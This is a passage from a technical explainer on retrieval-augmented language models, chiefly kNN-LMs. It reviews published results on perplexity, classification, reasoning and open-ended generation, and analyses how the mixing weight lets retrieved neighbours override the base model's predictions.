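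When a phrase occurs in more than one segment of a training batch, the program blanks it out in one segment, and NPM has to find it in another. NPM did well on rare names, but it depended on a conventional search to narrow the corpus first. On one set of factual questions, its score fell from 34.5 to 16.1 when it searched the whole corpus instead of three passages chosen by BM25. It also can't easily write continuous text, because it is built to fill a blank using the words on both sides.

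*Copy Is All You Need* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2023) adapts phrase retrieval to writing text. Its system, Copy Generator, extends a text by choosing the phrase whose vector best matches the text so far. It builds each phrase's vector by joining a vector for the first token to one for the last, so it can handle phrases of many lengths while storing vectors only for single tokens. It also ranks tokens from the ordinary vocabulary alongside the phrases, so it can still continue the text when no phrase fits.

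For example, after "The Dune film was released", the Copy Generator copies "in theaters on October 22, 2021 in the United States" in one step and a phrase about the film's reception in the next. It then takes "Before", "that" and a comma from its vocabulary and copies a phrase about the premiere. Such long phrases are unusual. When the system always took the best match, 58% of the pieces it wrote were single words and 20% were pairs. Human judges still preferred its continuations for 48 of 100 prompts and an ordinary transformer's for 28, but the Copy Generator had twice as many parameters.

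Once the Copy Generator copies a phrase, that phrase becomes part of the context for its next choice. The model therefore processes some of the text it retrieves, but only after adding it to the output.

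## What do kNN-LMs gain, and where does the gain come from?

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the kNN-LM by measuring perplexity, and the datastore lowered it in every test. They tried datastores of text that the base model had already trained on, of further text of the same kind, and of text from another domain. Every base model had 247 million parameters. The last column gives the perplexity of an ordinary model trained on the datastore's text:

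| Test text | Base model's training text | Datastore | Base model alone | With datastore | Trained on the datastore's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.65 |
| Books | Books | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 | 11.89 |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 2.9 billion tokens | 19.59 | 13.73 | 15.17 |
| Books | Wikipedia, 2.9 billion tokens | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 | 11.89 |

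On WikiText-103, retrieving from text the model had already trained on lowered its perplexity by 2.5 points, without any further training. An older method, which searches earlier parts of the same test document, lowered perplexity only to 18.27. This may be because transformers can already copy from recent text through attention.

Searching new Wikipedia text in a datastore worked better than training on it. A model trained on 100 million tokens had lower perplexity than the one trained on all 2.9 billion once its datastore held 1.6 billion entries, and its perplexity was still falling at 2.9 billion. The comparison somewhat favours the datastore, because the fully trained model had to fit about 30 times as much text into the same 247 million parameters, while the datastore added a stored vector for every token. A larger model trained on the full text would have been a fairer comparison,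 but Khandelwal and colleagues didn't train one.

Adding a datastore of books made a model trained on Wikipedia much better at predicting books, but training on books worked far better. The datastore closed about 14 of the 23 perplexity points between the Wikipedia model and the book model, though one caption in the paper gives the improvement as the full 23. Measured in log-probability, which training improves, the datastore closed about half the gap.

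### Translation, classification and removable text

In *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2020), Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues added a datastore to a German–English translation system. Each key represented the German sentence and the English translation so far, and each value was the next English token. They scored the output by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the datastore, the system, trained mainly on news, averaged 33.8 on medical, legal and computing texts, the Koran and film subtitles. With a datastore of translations from the same domain as the test text, it averaged 42.6, slightly above the best earlier result from systems trained on those domains (41.3).

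The gain depended on what the datastore held. A datastore of 770 million tokens from the system's own training data raised the average by only one point, to 34.9. The Koran datastore had 450,000 tokens, yet it raised the score on that text from 16.3 to 19.5. Irrelevant entries did no harm as long as relevant ones were there too. Combining all the datastores into one raised the average slightly, to 43.0.

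Classification gained much less. *kNN-Prompt* (Shi, Michael and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 Large on nine tasks without giving it any examples. To judge a film review, for instance, the model reads the review followed by "It was", and a program compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". A datastore of 465 million tokens raised average accuracy only from 56.2% to 56.6%. In more than half of cases, the neighbours didn't include the label word. A similar context might continue with "silly", for example, which doesn't help if the program compares only "great" and "terrible".

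Shi and colleagues therefore also counted words related to each label, and corrected for how likely each label word was regardless of the review. These two changes brought accuracy to 69.6% with the datastore and 67.1% without it, so most of the improvement did not come from retrieval. In *Memory Decoder*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) later ran a plain kNN-LM on the same nine tasks and found no average gain (67.24% with the datastore and 67.45% without).

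A datastore can also keep legally risky text out of a model's parameters. *SILO Language Models* (2023) describes a model trained only on low-risk text, mostly under permissive licences, with everything else kept in a datastore. People who object to the use of their work can have it deleted from the datastore, and the system can trace a prediction back to individual sentences. On kinds of text missing from its training data, the model alone predicted worse than Pythia, which was trained without such restrictions. Adding the datastore greatly narrowed the gap in perplexity and sometimes put the model ahead. The hidden states used for searching were also much more robust to unfamiliar text than the model's own predictions were. This fits Khandelwal and colleagues' suspicion that representing a context is easier than predicting what follows it.

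### Smaller gains on stronger models

All of these systems used models that are now small and old, and larger models gain less. Cao and colleagues gave a WikiText-103 datastore to four sizes of GPT-2, a family of models from 2019 whose training data left out Wikipedia. They compared it with two other ways of using the same text. In one, a BM25 search put new passages in the prompt every four tokens. In the other, they trained the whole model further on the text. These are the perplexities:

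| GPT-2 model | Alone | Passages in the prompt | kNN-LM | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.89 | 18.46 | 15.62 | 14.76 |
| Medium | 18.29 | 14.01 | 12.95 | 12.78 |
| Large | 15.80 | 12.09 | 12.21 | 11.10 |
| XL | 14.39 | 11.21 | 11.30 | 10.16 |

The kNN-LM lowered perplexity by 37% for the smallest model and 21% for the largest. It clearly beat passages in the prompt with the two smaller models, but was slightly worse with the two larger ones. Further training beat both at every size, but it lowered average accuracy on the nine classification tasks from 67.45% to 60.84%. A higher λ might have helped the kNN-LM here, since Cao and colleagues fixed it at 0.25 and Khandelwal and colleagues had needed a much higher value for a new domain.

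Geng and colleagues measured the gains on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They built a general datastore of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and a maths datastore of 200 million tokens from about 3,900 textbooks. They then tested each model on Wikipedia text and on maths textbooks, with both datastores:

| Model | Test text | No datastore | Matching datastore | Other datastore |
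|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Wikipedia | 10.63 | 9.74 | 11.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | Wikipedia | 9.70 | 9.32 | 10.37 |
| Mistral 7B | Wikipedia | 9.72 | 9.29 | 10.49 |
| Llama 2 7B | Maths | 7.90 | 7.23 | 8.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | Maths | 5.36 | 5.22 | 6.03 |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 5.64 | 5.59 | 6.41 |

With a matching datastore, Llama 2 gained about 8% on both Wikipedia and maths text. The two stronger models gained about 4% on Wikipedia and 1% to 3% on maths. All three models did worse with the wrong datastore than with no datastore.

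Setting λ to zero restores the base model, so a mismatched datastore doesn't have to do harm. But Geng and colleagues tuned each datastore on its own kind of text, with λ never below 0.1. Even at 0.1, neighbours that never include the right token raise the perplexity per token by 11%. A rule that lowers λ when the neighbours are distant, like the one Drozdov and colleagues used, would probably have prevented much of the harm, but it wouldn't have made the matching datastores much more useful to the stronger models.

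### Why does text the model has already seen help?

A datastore of new text gives the model new information, but on WikiText-103 the base model had already trained on every entry. Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether the datastore helped by supplying text the model had forgotten. They trained a second model without dropout, a technique that discourages memorisation by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. The second model eventually predicted every training token correctly, but mixing its predictions with the original model's lowered perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. Mixing in an n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short word sequences, lowered it by 0.2. So memorising the text or matching its exact wording does not account for the full gain.

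Xu and colleagues recovered about half of the gain without retrieval. They trained a second output layer, with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It predicts from the input to the last feed-forward block, which also supplies the best datastore keys, while the base model's output layer uses that block's output. Mixing the two layers' predictions lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, compared with 19.10 for a kNN-LM. They attribute 55% of the kNN-LM's gain to combining two internal representations of the same context. The second layer alone scored 22.58, worse than the base model, so the two must often make different mistakes.

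Xu and colleagues also trained a new output layer on the vector that the base model already predicts from. Mixing its predictions with the base model's lowered perplexity to 20.69, which is about three quarters of the improvement they got with the earlier vector. The new layer alone had a perplexity of 20.92. Much of the 55% may therefore come from training another output layer after the rest of the network is finished, rather than from using a second representation.

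The other half of the gain is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues trained up to nine vectors for each token to test whether the kNN-LM benefits from having thousands of stored vectors per token instead of one, but the results didn't consistently improve. Perplexity kept falling as they added more of the real datastore, even between 90% and 100% of it. The stored contexts seem to contain information that the extra trained vectors lacked.

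An ordinary output layer computes every token's probability from a single vector of limited size, so it can't produce every possible set of probabilities. Xu and colleagues suspected that the datastore gets around this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck. In *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested whether the base model's output layer could reproduce the kNN-LM's predictions if it received the right vector. They used optimisation to find such a vector for each prediction, which gave a perplexity of 16.76, close to the kNN-LM's 16.92 and far below the base model's 20.13. The output layer can therefore express the better predictions, but the earlier layers don't supply the vectors that would produce them, and Chiang and colleagues couldn't say why.

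Xu and colleagues found that approximate search beat exact search, and they suspect this is because it kept the system from relying too closely on its training text. Their breakdown by word fits that explanation. Words that occur in many different contexts gained more from the approximation, while predictable ones such as "Francisco", which usually follows "San", did better with exact search. They also cite an earlier finding by He and colleagues that perplexity fell from 16.46 to 16.25 when the keys were cut to half their length.

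Tuning the temperature can change perplexity more than switching between approximate and exact search does. One design can therefore look worse than another just because nobody tuned its temperature.

Chiang and colleagues propose that kNN-LMs are better at ignoring irrelevant details in their training text. A model trained on the sentence "I was drunk when I left the party, so it was dangerous to drive" should learn that being drunk makes driving dangerous, whether or not there was a party. To test this, the researchers invented 500 villagers and trained models on sentences that gave each villager's name, an irrelevant description and the name of a child. At test time they left out the description. GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B both predicted the children's names better with a datastore, though GPT-2 XL was still far from perfect.

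But a model can gain this advantage without looking up individual examples. Chiang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next token directly from the datastore's keys, then mixed its predictions with the base model's. On the invented sentences about villagers, this lowered perplexity from 19.66 to 10.76, compared with 17.69 for the kNN-LM. On WikiText-103, the network achieved a little less than half of the datastore's gain, so retrieval seems to help with real text in some way that the invented sentences don't capture.

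Repeated wording may account for part of that difference. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, a test passage about the Gallipoli campaign describes people gathering at memorials on Anzac Day "to honour" the dead. The training text contained almost the same passage, and the neighbours gave "honour" a probability of 0.995, compared with 0.025 from the base model.

Nishida and colleagues, in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, measured how the gain changes when the test text overlaps less with the training text. They moved documents with many unusual word sequences out of the WikiText-103 training text and used them for testing. A datastore lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity by 25% with the original split (from 14.37 to 10.74), but by 9% with the new one (from 17.30 to 15.68). The new test text also has more rare words, which may have contributed to the smaller gain.

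### Rare contexts and rare words

Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the datastore helps most with rare patterns, such as facts and names. They based this on examples in which the neighbours did much better than the base model. Examples chosen this way can't show how often the neighbours do worse in similar cases.

It also leaves open whether the context or the next word has to be rare. In the Gallipoli example and the passage about the New Zealand rugby team, the contexts are unusual, but the next words, "honour" and "development", are ordinary. Predicting a rare word is a different problem, because the datastore may hold tens of thousands of entries for a common word and only a few for an unusual name.

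Nishida and colleagues examined rare next words separately, using GPT-2 XL and their new split. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, the neighbours gave the correct token a lower average probability than the base model did. The gap was widest for tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences. Only the most common tokens gained. Two of their examples show the difference:

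| Correct token | Entries in the datastore | Base model's average probability | Neighbours' average probability | How often it was among the 1,024 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 52% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 99% |

One of the FreeBSD cases comes from a passage that introduces FreeBSD, a free operating system, and later breaks off after "Although for legal reasons". The base model could probably copy "FreeBSD" from earlier in the passage. The three nearest entries held "the", "Perl" and "a".

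Nishida and colleagues found several reasons why the search misses rare tokens. The keys for a rare token vary more in their distance from their common centre, and the entry closest to each key usually holds a different token. Compression also distorts the keys of rare tokens more than those of common ones. Retrieving more neighbours makes it more likely that the right token is among them, but also brings in more wrong tokens that compete with it.

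These averages don't prove that the kNN-LM has worse perplexity on rare words. Suppose a rare token occurs twice. The base model gives it probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, and the neighbours give it 0.1 and 0.3. With λ at 0.25, the mixed probabilities are 0.4 and about 0.076. The average probability falls from 0.25 to 0.24, but perplexity improves from about 45 to 6, because very low probabilities raise perplexity sharply. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can differ from perplexity. Their result still shows that the datastore often lowers the probability of rare words that the base model predicts well.

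They found no special benefit for rare contexts either, but they measured rarity by the last few tokens before the prediction. The rugby passage ends with the common phrase "impact on the". The team and the tour described earlier made the passage unusual, and counting short phrases doesn't capture that.

*Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, 2026) tested rare words in another way, by checking whether models assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one paired with it. On sentences with relative clauses and rare vocabulary, GPT-2 XL was correct 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding a datastore raised this to 70%, while accuracy on sentences with common vocabulary rose from 89% to 95%. The gap between rare and common vocabulary also narrowed for the other two kinds of grammar tested, though it never closed.

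This doesn't contradict Nishida and colleagues, because the rare words in these sentences are often part of the context, while the choice can depend on a common word, such as "is" or "are". Liu and Kim also found that 16 neighbours worked better than 1,024 on the sentences with rare vocabulary. The most useful neighbours came from sentences with the same grammatical structure as the test sentence. Even randomly chosen sentences with that structure helped more than sentences with similar vectors but a different structure.

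## Why do better predictions not bring better reasoning or better text?

Perplexity depends on how much probability a model gives to each word of an existing text. A model's answer to a question usually depends on which word it ranks first, so a datastore can lower perplexity without improving the answers. Geng and colleagues tested whether answers improve too, using the systems whose perplexities they had already measured: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with either the general datastore or the maths datastore.

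### Small gains on classification, small losses on reasoning

The published paper by Geng and colleagues covers 20 tasks. In the first version, they counted 22 datasets, probably including the two texts they used to measure perplexity. Nine tasks ask for a classification, such as whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Geng and colleagues call these memory-intensive because they believe a model can solve them by matching patterns. They class the other 11 as reasoning tasks, including factual questions (Natural Questions and HotpotQA), school science (ARC and OpenBookQA), common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande) and school maths (GSM8K).

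They kept the λ that had given the lowest perplexity, which was 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.1 for the other two models. Averaged over the tasks, their scores in percent come to:

| Model | Datastore | 9 classification tasks | 11 reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 71.3 | 41.2 |
| | General | 72.0 | 40.5 |
| | Maths | 69.9 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 73.4 | 47.4 |
| | General | 73.5 | 46.7 |
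| | Maths | 73.4 | 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 73.1 | 47.2 |
| | General | 72.8 | 46.9 |
| | Maths | 73.5 | 46.8 |

On classification, the general datastore raised the score in 18 of 27 comparisons and lowered it in five. The maths datastore helped about as often as it hurt. Most changes were small, and some of the larger ones came from very few examples. CommitmentBank, which tests whether one sentence implies another, has only 56 items, since its scores move in steps of 1.79 points. Llama 3 gained seven points there by answering four more items correctly. Llama 3 also fell from 70.76% to 61.37% on another test of the same kind with the general datastore, and Llama 2 fell from 64.15% to 50.39% at spotting partisan news with the maths datastore.

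Reasoning scores fell in 56 of 66 comparisons and rose in nine. Llama 2 with the general datastore had the two largest losses, from 41.81% to 38.31% on the harder ARC questions and from 14.83% to 12.05% on GSM8K. The GSM8K loss was almost a fifth of its correct answers. But 62 of the 66 changes were smaller than two points, and the average loss was about half a point. Geng and colleagues title this section "kNN-LMs Hurt Reasoning Performance", which is right about the direction of the effect but could make it seem larger than it was.

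They also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction. The losses on reasoning were significant with both datastores (p = 0.0007 and p = 0.000001). The gains on classification were significant only with the general datastore (p = 0.036). A low p-value here means that the losses were consistent, and even a loss of half a point can be consistent. The comparisons also overlap, since all three models answered the same questions.

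One would expect a λ of 0.1 or 0.2 to produce small changes. Geng and colleagues say that Mistral's settings hardly changed its predictions and mostly added some randomness. Llama 2, with twice the λ, had three of the four losses of at least two points.

The lack of improvement on Natural Questions and HotpotQA was surprising because both draw on Wikipedia, as does the general datastore. But only 140 million of the datastore's tokens come from Wikipedia, about a twentieth as many as in the English Wikipedia corpus that Khandelwal and colleagues used, so most of the articles behind the questions were probably missing. These two results are therefore weak evidence about how well a kNN-LM uses a fact that its datastore contains.

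Some of the perplexity gain also came from wording that the test documents shared with the datastore, and new questions rarely repeat stored wording. When Geng and colleagues removed every test document that shared eight consecutive words with the datastore, Llama 2's gain on Wikipedia text shrank from 8% to 1%, and Mistral's became a slight loss. Llama 2's gain on maths textbooks stayed at 8%, but the maths datastore lowered its GSM8K score to 13.48%.

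### Votes for words that fit the sentence

Geng and colleagues examined individual failures to see what the neighbours had contributed. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, Llama 2 alone correctly answers Tesco, but with the datastore it answers Asda. The nearest entry comes from a text about shop opening hours, where "Asda" follows the words "Supermarket giant". The next two hold "Tesco" and the start of "Morrisons". All three are British supermarkets, so each name fits the sentence, but none of the three passages shows which chain is the largest.

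The system can lose a fact in the same way when a question has two conditions. One HotpotQA question asks for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in *Twin Peaks*. The base model correctly names Don S. Davis. The neighbours come only from passages about *Stargate SG-1*, and the system that uses them answers Michael Shanks, who meets only the first condition.

A name that spans several tokens can go wrong partway through. Asked whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson is older, the base model correctly answers Richardson. With the datastore, it answers Terry Gilliam, who isn't in the question. Several entries for "Terry" in the news part of the datastore continue with "Gilliam", so once the system has written the first name, the neighbours make the wrong surname more likely. Geng and colleagues conclude that kNN-LMs tend to retrieve names that are frequent in the corpus,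 which fits the finding in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* that the neighbours help more with common tokens than with rare ones.

For arithmetic, the neighbours can indicate at most that a number should come next. One problem is to add up three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The base model correctly answers 11. The system with retrieval answers 10, because the nearest entries include 10 and 14 from textbook problems about scheduling.

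The votes can also be right by accident. Llama 2 gave a negative label to a film review that called its subject "humorous, artsy, and even cute". Adding the maths datastore corrected the label because one of the neighbours was the word "positive", from a sentence about researchers coding their data so that higher scores meant a more positive response.

Geng and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often each kind occurs. They do show what is missing from the design. On the Copsi question, the three nearest passages are about Copsi's return to York, the rivers at York, and Two Rivers Press, the publisher in Reading. The first two together contain the answer. In a prompt, attention could connect them. In a kNN-LM, each passage only adds weight to the token stored with it, and the one about the publisher adds weight to "founded". These are the probabilities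 in the paper's illustration:

| Token | Base model | Neighbours | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouse | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| founded | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

"Ouse" becomes slightly more likely, but "founded" overtakes it. The kNN-LM has no step that joins passages, which would also explain why it didn't improve in BehnamGhader and colleagues' tests when it had more of the necessary statements.

The base model could make up for this by working out the first step from its parameters without writing it out, but that is hard even for much newer models. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tests DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off. They correctly answered only 37–64% of two-step questions from memory, although they could recall every fact involved. When the prompt contained the facts, with invented names and 16 decoy chains, they answered at least 94% correctly, even when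 the questions required three steps.

A kNN-LM would find the answer more easily if it wrote out its reasoning. After the words "Copsi lived in York, which stands on the rivers", the York entry should be a close match, and a search for the next token could find "Ouse". Geng and colleagues gave the models no worked examples for HotpotQA, so their results don't show how much writing out the reasoning would help.

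### When the neighbours override a correct answer

Suppose that the base model prefers the correct token a to a wrong token b, while the neighbours prefer b. The two gaps are:

gₗₘ = pₗₘ(a) − pₗₘ(b)

gₖₙₙ = pₖₙₙ(b) − pₖₙₙ(a)

Both are positive. Putting each token's probabilities into the mixture formula and subtracting gives:

p(b) − p(a) = λ · gₖₙₙ − (1 − λ) · gₗₘ

The wrong token comes out ahead when this difference is positive, that is, when

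λ · gₖₙₙ > (1 − λ) · gₗₘ

Han and colleagues give this condition for mixing a trained memory's predictions into a base model's, and it holds for neighbours as well. Here it is with invented numbers for the supermarket question:

| Token | Base model | Neighbours | Mixed, λ = 0.1 | Mixed, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesco | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Asda | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The base model's gap is 0.10 and the neighbours' gap is 0.50. With λ at 0.1, the neighbours' weighted gap is 0.05 and the base model's is 0.09, so Tesco stays ahead. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.10 and 0.08, so Asda moves ahead. The switch happens when λ is one sixth.

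Even a low λ can decide the answer when the base model gives two words nearly equal probabilities. In the Copsi illustration, the base model puts "Ouse" only 0.01 ahead of "founded", while the neighbours put "founded" 0.11 ahead, so "founded" passes "Ouse" once λ exceeds about 0.083. The illustration uses a λ of 0.5, but the 0.1 that Geng and colleagues used for Llama 3 and Mistral would have been enough.

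A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so when λ is small, the neighbours can't overturn a large lead in the language model's own prediction. With λ at 0.1, they can't overturn a lead of more than 0.11. This limit rises to 0.25 for a λ of 0.2 and to 0.33 for a λ of 0.25. Once λ is above 0.5, the neighbours can overturn any lead.

The same limits apply when the base model is wrong and the neighbours are right. Suppose the base model gives the correct token a probability of 0.006 and a wrong token 0.5, while the neighbours give the correct token a probability of 1. With λ at 0.1, the correct token rises to about 0.105 and the wrong one falls to 0.45. If every token behaved like this, perplexity would drop from 167 to 9.5, but the model would still choose the wrong token every time.

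### Tuning the weight for the task

Geng and colleagues had chosen λ for its effect on perplexity, so they checked whether another value would suit the tasks better. On a small set of questions with known answers, they searched for the λ that gave those answers the highest probability, while also trying different temperatures and numbers of neighbours from the general datastore. They started λ at 0.5, and it fell to about zero for OpenBookQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For three sentiment tasks, the best values were 0.09, 0.19 and 0.22.

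A best value of zero is a stronger result than it may seem. The log-probability of the correct tokens is a concave function of λ, so λ = 0 is best only if the curve doesn't rise at that point. Its slope there is the sum of

pₖₙₙ / pₗₘ − 1

over the correct tokens. Zero is therefore the best value only if the ratio of the neighbours' probability to the base model's averages no more than 1. Rare but large gains would prevent that. If the neighbours made one correct token in 50 a hundred times likelier and gave the other 49 nothing, the average ratio would be 2, and a positive λ would help. On these questions, then, the neighbours weren't even an occasional source of large gains.

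However, a datastore that lacks most of the relevant articles would give the same result. The comparison also somewhat favours the sentiment tasks, because Geng and colleagues accepted several words for each sentiment label and tuned λ on whichever word the system already gave the highest probability. Each factual question had only one correct answer.

### Guaranteeing the answer

Geng and colleagues therefore also tested oracle retrieval. For each of the three question sets, they built a datastore from its own training and test examples, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. These are the results:

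| Questions | Perplexity, base model | Perplexity, with datastore | Score, base model | Score, with datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 255.76 | 9.41 | 55.80 | 95.60 |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 | 8.91 | 23.64 | 46.40 |
| HotpotQA | 158.26 | 8.15 | 25.14 | 49.85 |

The scores for Natural Questions and HotpotQA measure word overlap with the correct answer. Both roughly doubled but stayed below 50, even though the answer was there to copy. Geng and colleagues take this as evidence that bad retrieval can't explain all the failures, and they write in their abstract that this result places an upper bound on how well kNN-LMs can reason.

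The weight given to the neighbours, λ, could explain the result just as well. The paper doesn't give λ for the oracle test, but the base model's scores match Llama 3's in the main experiments, where λ was 0.1. If λ was also 0.1 here, neighbours that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would raise its mixed probability to at least 0.1. That alone would bring perplexity below 10, and all three values are just below 10. The neighbours would then have been close to perfect, but their weight would have been too low to overturn any wrong token that the base model rated more than 0.11 above the correct one.

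This would also explain why the results were so much better on OpenBookQA than on the other two sets. OpenBookQA is multiple choice, so the system only has to rank the listed answers. The base model gave a typical token of the correct answer a probability of about 0.004, and raising that to about 0.1 will usually put the correct answer ahead of the other options. On the other two sets, the system writes the answer itself, so at each step the correct token needs a higher probability than every other token in the vocabulary. If the base model gives "The" a high probability as the first token, a probability of 0.1 for the right name may not be enough.

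So the test doesn't establish an upper bound. With neighbours this good and λ above 0.5, the correct token would be the most probable at every step. But that wouldn't show reasoning either, because the datastore contained the test questions with their answers, and the system would only have to copy the answers. A test of reasoning would need a datastore that included the articles on Copsi and York but not the question, and the right entries would have to be among the neighbours.

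Geng and colleagues limited their datastores to 610 million tokens because of their computing budget. They think it unlikely, though not impossible, that larger datastores would improve reasoning, and say that larger base models might behave differently. A larger datastore would contain more single facts, such as a sentence that names Tesco as the largest chain, so it could well help with questions that need only one fact. But it wouldn't add a step that connects Copsi to York's rivers. The case for a limit on reasoning rests more on the lack of such a step in the design than on the oracle scores.

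### Open-ended text

Writing a long text tests predictions differently, because the model has to continue from its own words. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) gave three systems the first 128 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and had them write the next 256. The systems were a kNN-LM built on the smallest GPT-2 model, the original kNN-LM of Khandelwal and colleagues, and TRIME, whose base model was trained with retrieval. The systems' datastores lowered perplexity by 9% to 15%.

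Wang and colleagues scored the texts automatically in several ways. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human-written ones. RankGen is a model that rates how well a continuation fits its opening. The name overlap compares the people, places and other named things in the generated text with those in the real continuation. They also measured how surprising GPT-3 found each text, and how much each text repeated its words. Each cell gives the score without and then with the datastore:

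| Measure | Better if | GPT-2 small | Original kNN-LM | TRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | Higher | 77.7 → 79.2 | 89.5 → 90.7 | 90.6 → 87.3 |
| RankGen | Higher | 11.7 → 11.7 | 12.9 → 12.5 | 13.1 → 12.5 |
| Name overlap | Higher | 14.2 → 13.1 | 12.1 → 9.8 | 11.3 → 9.8 |
| GPT-3 perplexity | Lower | 13.1 → 14.8 | 20.4 → 28.9 | 22.2 → 23.8 |
| Repetition | Lower | 56.7 → 53.3 | 41.8 → 37.9 | 40.1 → 38.5 |

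Less repetition was the only improvement that all three models shared. The two kNN-LMs scored slightly higher on MAUVE, but TRIME scored lower, so training a model for retrieval didn't solve the problem. GPT-3 assigned the texts lower probability in every case. This may be partly because they repeated less, since repeated words are easy to predict.

The drop in name overlap is more informative, because one might expect a system that can copy from Wikipedia to invent fewer names. The measure is strict, though, because a sensible continuation can mention different people from those in the real text.

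The datastore made little difference however the program picked tokens. The main tests used nucleus sampling, drawing at random from the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability. Drawing from the 40 most likely tokens instead gave MAUVE scores of 87.1 without the datastore and 87.5 with it. Always taking the most likely token produced very poor text, with scores of 2.32 without the datastore and 2.44 with it.

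Wang and colleagues repeated the test on old books with a datastore of about 98 million tokens. Perplexity fell only from 28.9 to 28.2. MAUVE rose from 8.0 to 9.3, but the RankGen score and the name overlap fell. Texts written with and without the datastore contained flaws copied from the digitised books, such as missing spaces between words.

Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations, one by GPT-2 small and one by the kNN-LM built on it. They preferred GPT-2 small in 51% of cases and the kNN-LM in 49%, and found 37% of the decisions difficult. All three agreed on 17 of the 45 pairs, compared with about 11 expected by chance. With so few judgements, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it would probably have detected a large improvement.

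Both systems made serious mistakes. In a continuation by the plain model, a man born in 1584 or early 1585 held office until 1742. In one by the kNN-LM, a northbound road curved to the northeast and the northwest at once. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models would make the comparison easier for readers.

### Why lower perplexity didn't help the writing

To explain the result, Wang and colleagues compared the probability of each correct token with and without the datastore. The kNN-LM raised this probability for 42% of tokens and lowered it for 58%, similar to what He and colleagues had found. It lowered the probability for most tokens in every part of speech, and raised it less than 40% of the time for verbs, pronouns and adjectives.

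One test passage quotes a musician on art that breaks down "the barriers and the divisions between", and the correct next word is "people". The base model gave "people" the highest probability, 0.26, and gave "the" 0.20. With the datastore, both came to 0.23. Since λ was 0.25, the neighbours must have given "people" about 0.14 and "the" about 0.32. These values make the two sides of the override condition equal, at 0.045, so a slightly higher λ would have put the wrong word first. In another passage, the datastore lowered the probability of the correct word "to" from 0.78 to 0.64.

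Wang and colleagues suggest that in a long text, these many small losses cancel out the large gains on a minority of tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity already includes both, and by that measure the gains outweigh the losses. A bad vote also does more harm when the system writes, because it can put a wrong word in the text, and everything after it has to continue from that word. In a perplexity test, the next prediction starts again from human-written text.

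Retrieved neighbours can affect the generated text at many points. Drawing a token from the mixture is equivalent to drawing from the neighbours' probabilities with a chance of λ and from the base model's otherwise. With λ at 0.25, about 64 of the 256 tokens in each continuation would come from the neighbours' probabilities alone. Nucleus sampling changes that number somewhat because it excludes the least likely tokens.

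Retrieval also seems to become less reliable as the text gets longer. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of the neighbours' predictions, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. This entropy rose faster than that of the base model's predictions as the system generated text. In the first version of *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, the two sets of predictions also differed more as the text grew.

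The likely cause is exposure bias, a mismatch between the text used to develop a system and the text it generates. Every key in the datastore represents a human-written passage, so the search finds fewer close matches as generated text drifts away from such passages. However, Wang and colleagues report these trends only for generated text, so the neighbours' predictions might also spread out over a long human-written passage. Higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean worse predictions either, since many openings have several good continuations.

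Wang and colleagues also suspect, but didn't test, that retrieval makes it harder for a language model to recover from a mistake. A model can often return to sensible text after a few bad words by relying on the most recent words. But if the search uses the flawed text as its query, the neighbours it finds may make continuations with similar flaws more likely.

They found that the λ with the lowest perplexity wasn't necessarily the one with the best MAUVE score. They propose choosing λ separately for each prediction, as Drozdov and colleagues did for perplexity, so that the neighbours count only when their prediction is very confident. This should prevent many of the small losses, but not an error like "Terry Gilliam" if the neighbours agree strongly on the wrong name.

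## What does a search at every token cost, and can a trained network replace it?

A kNN-LM stores a vector for every token of its corpus and searches these vectors at every prediction, which takes a lot of space and time.

### Storage

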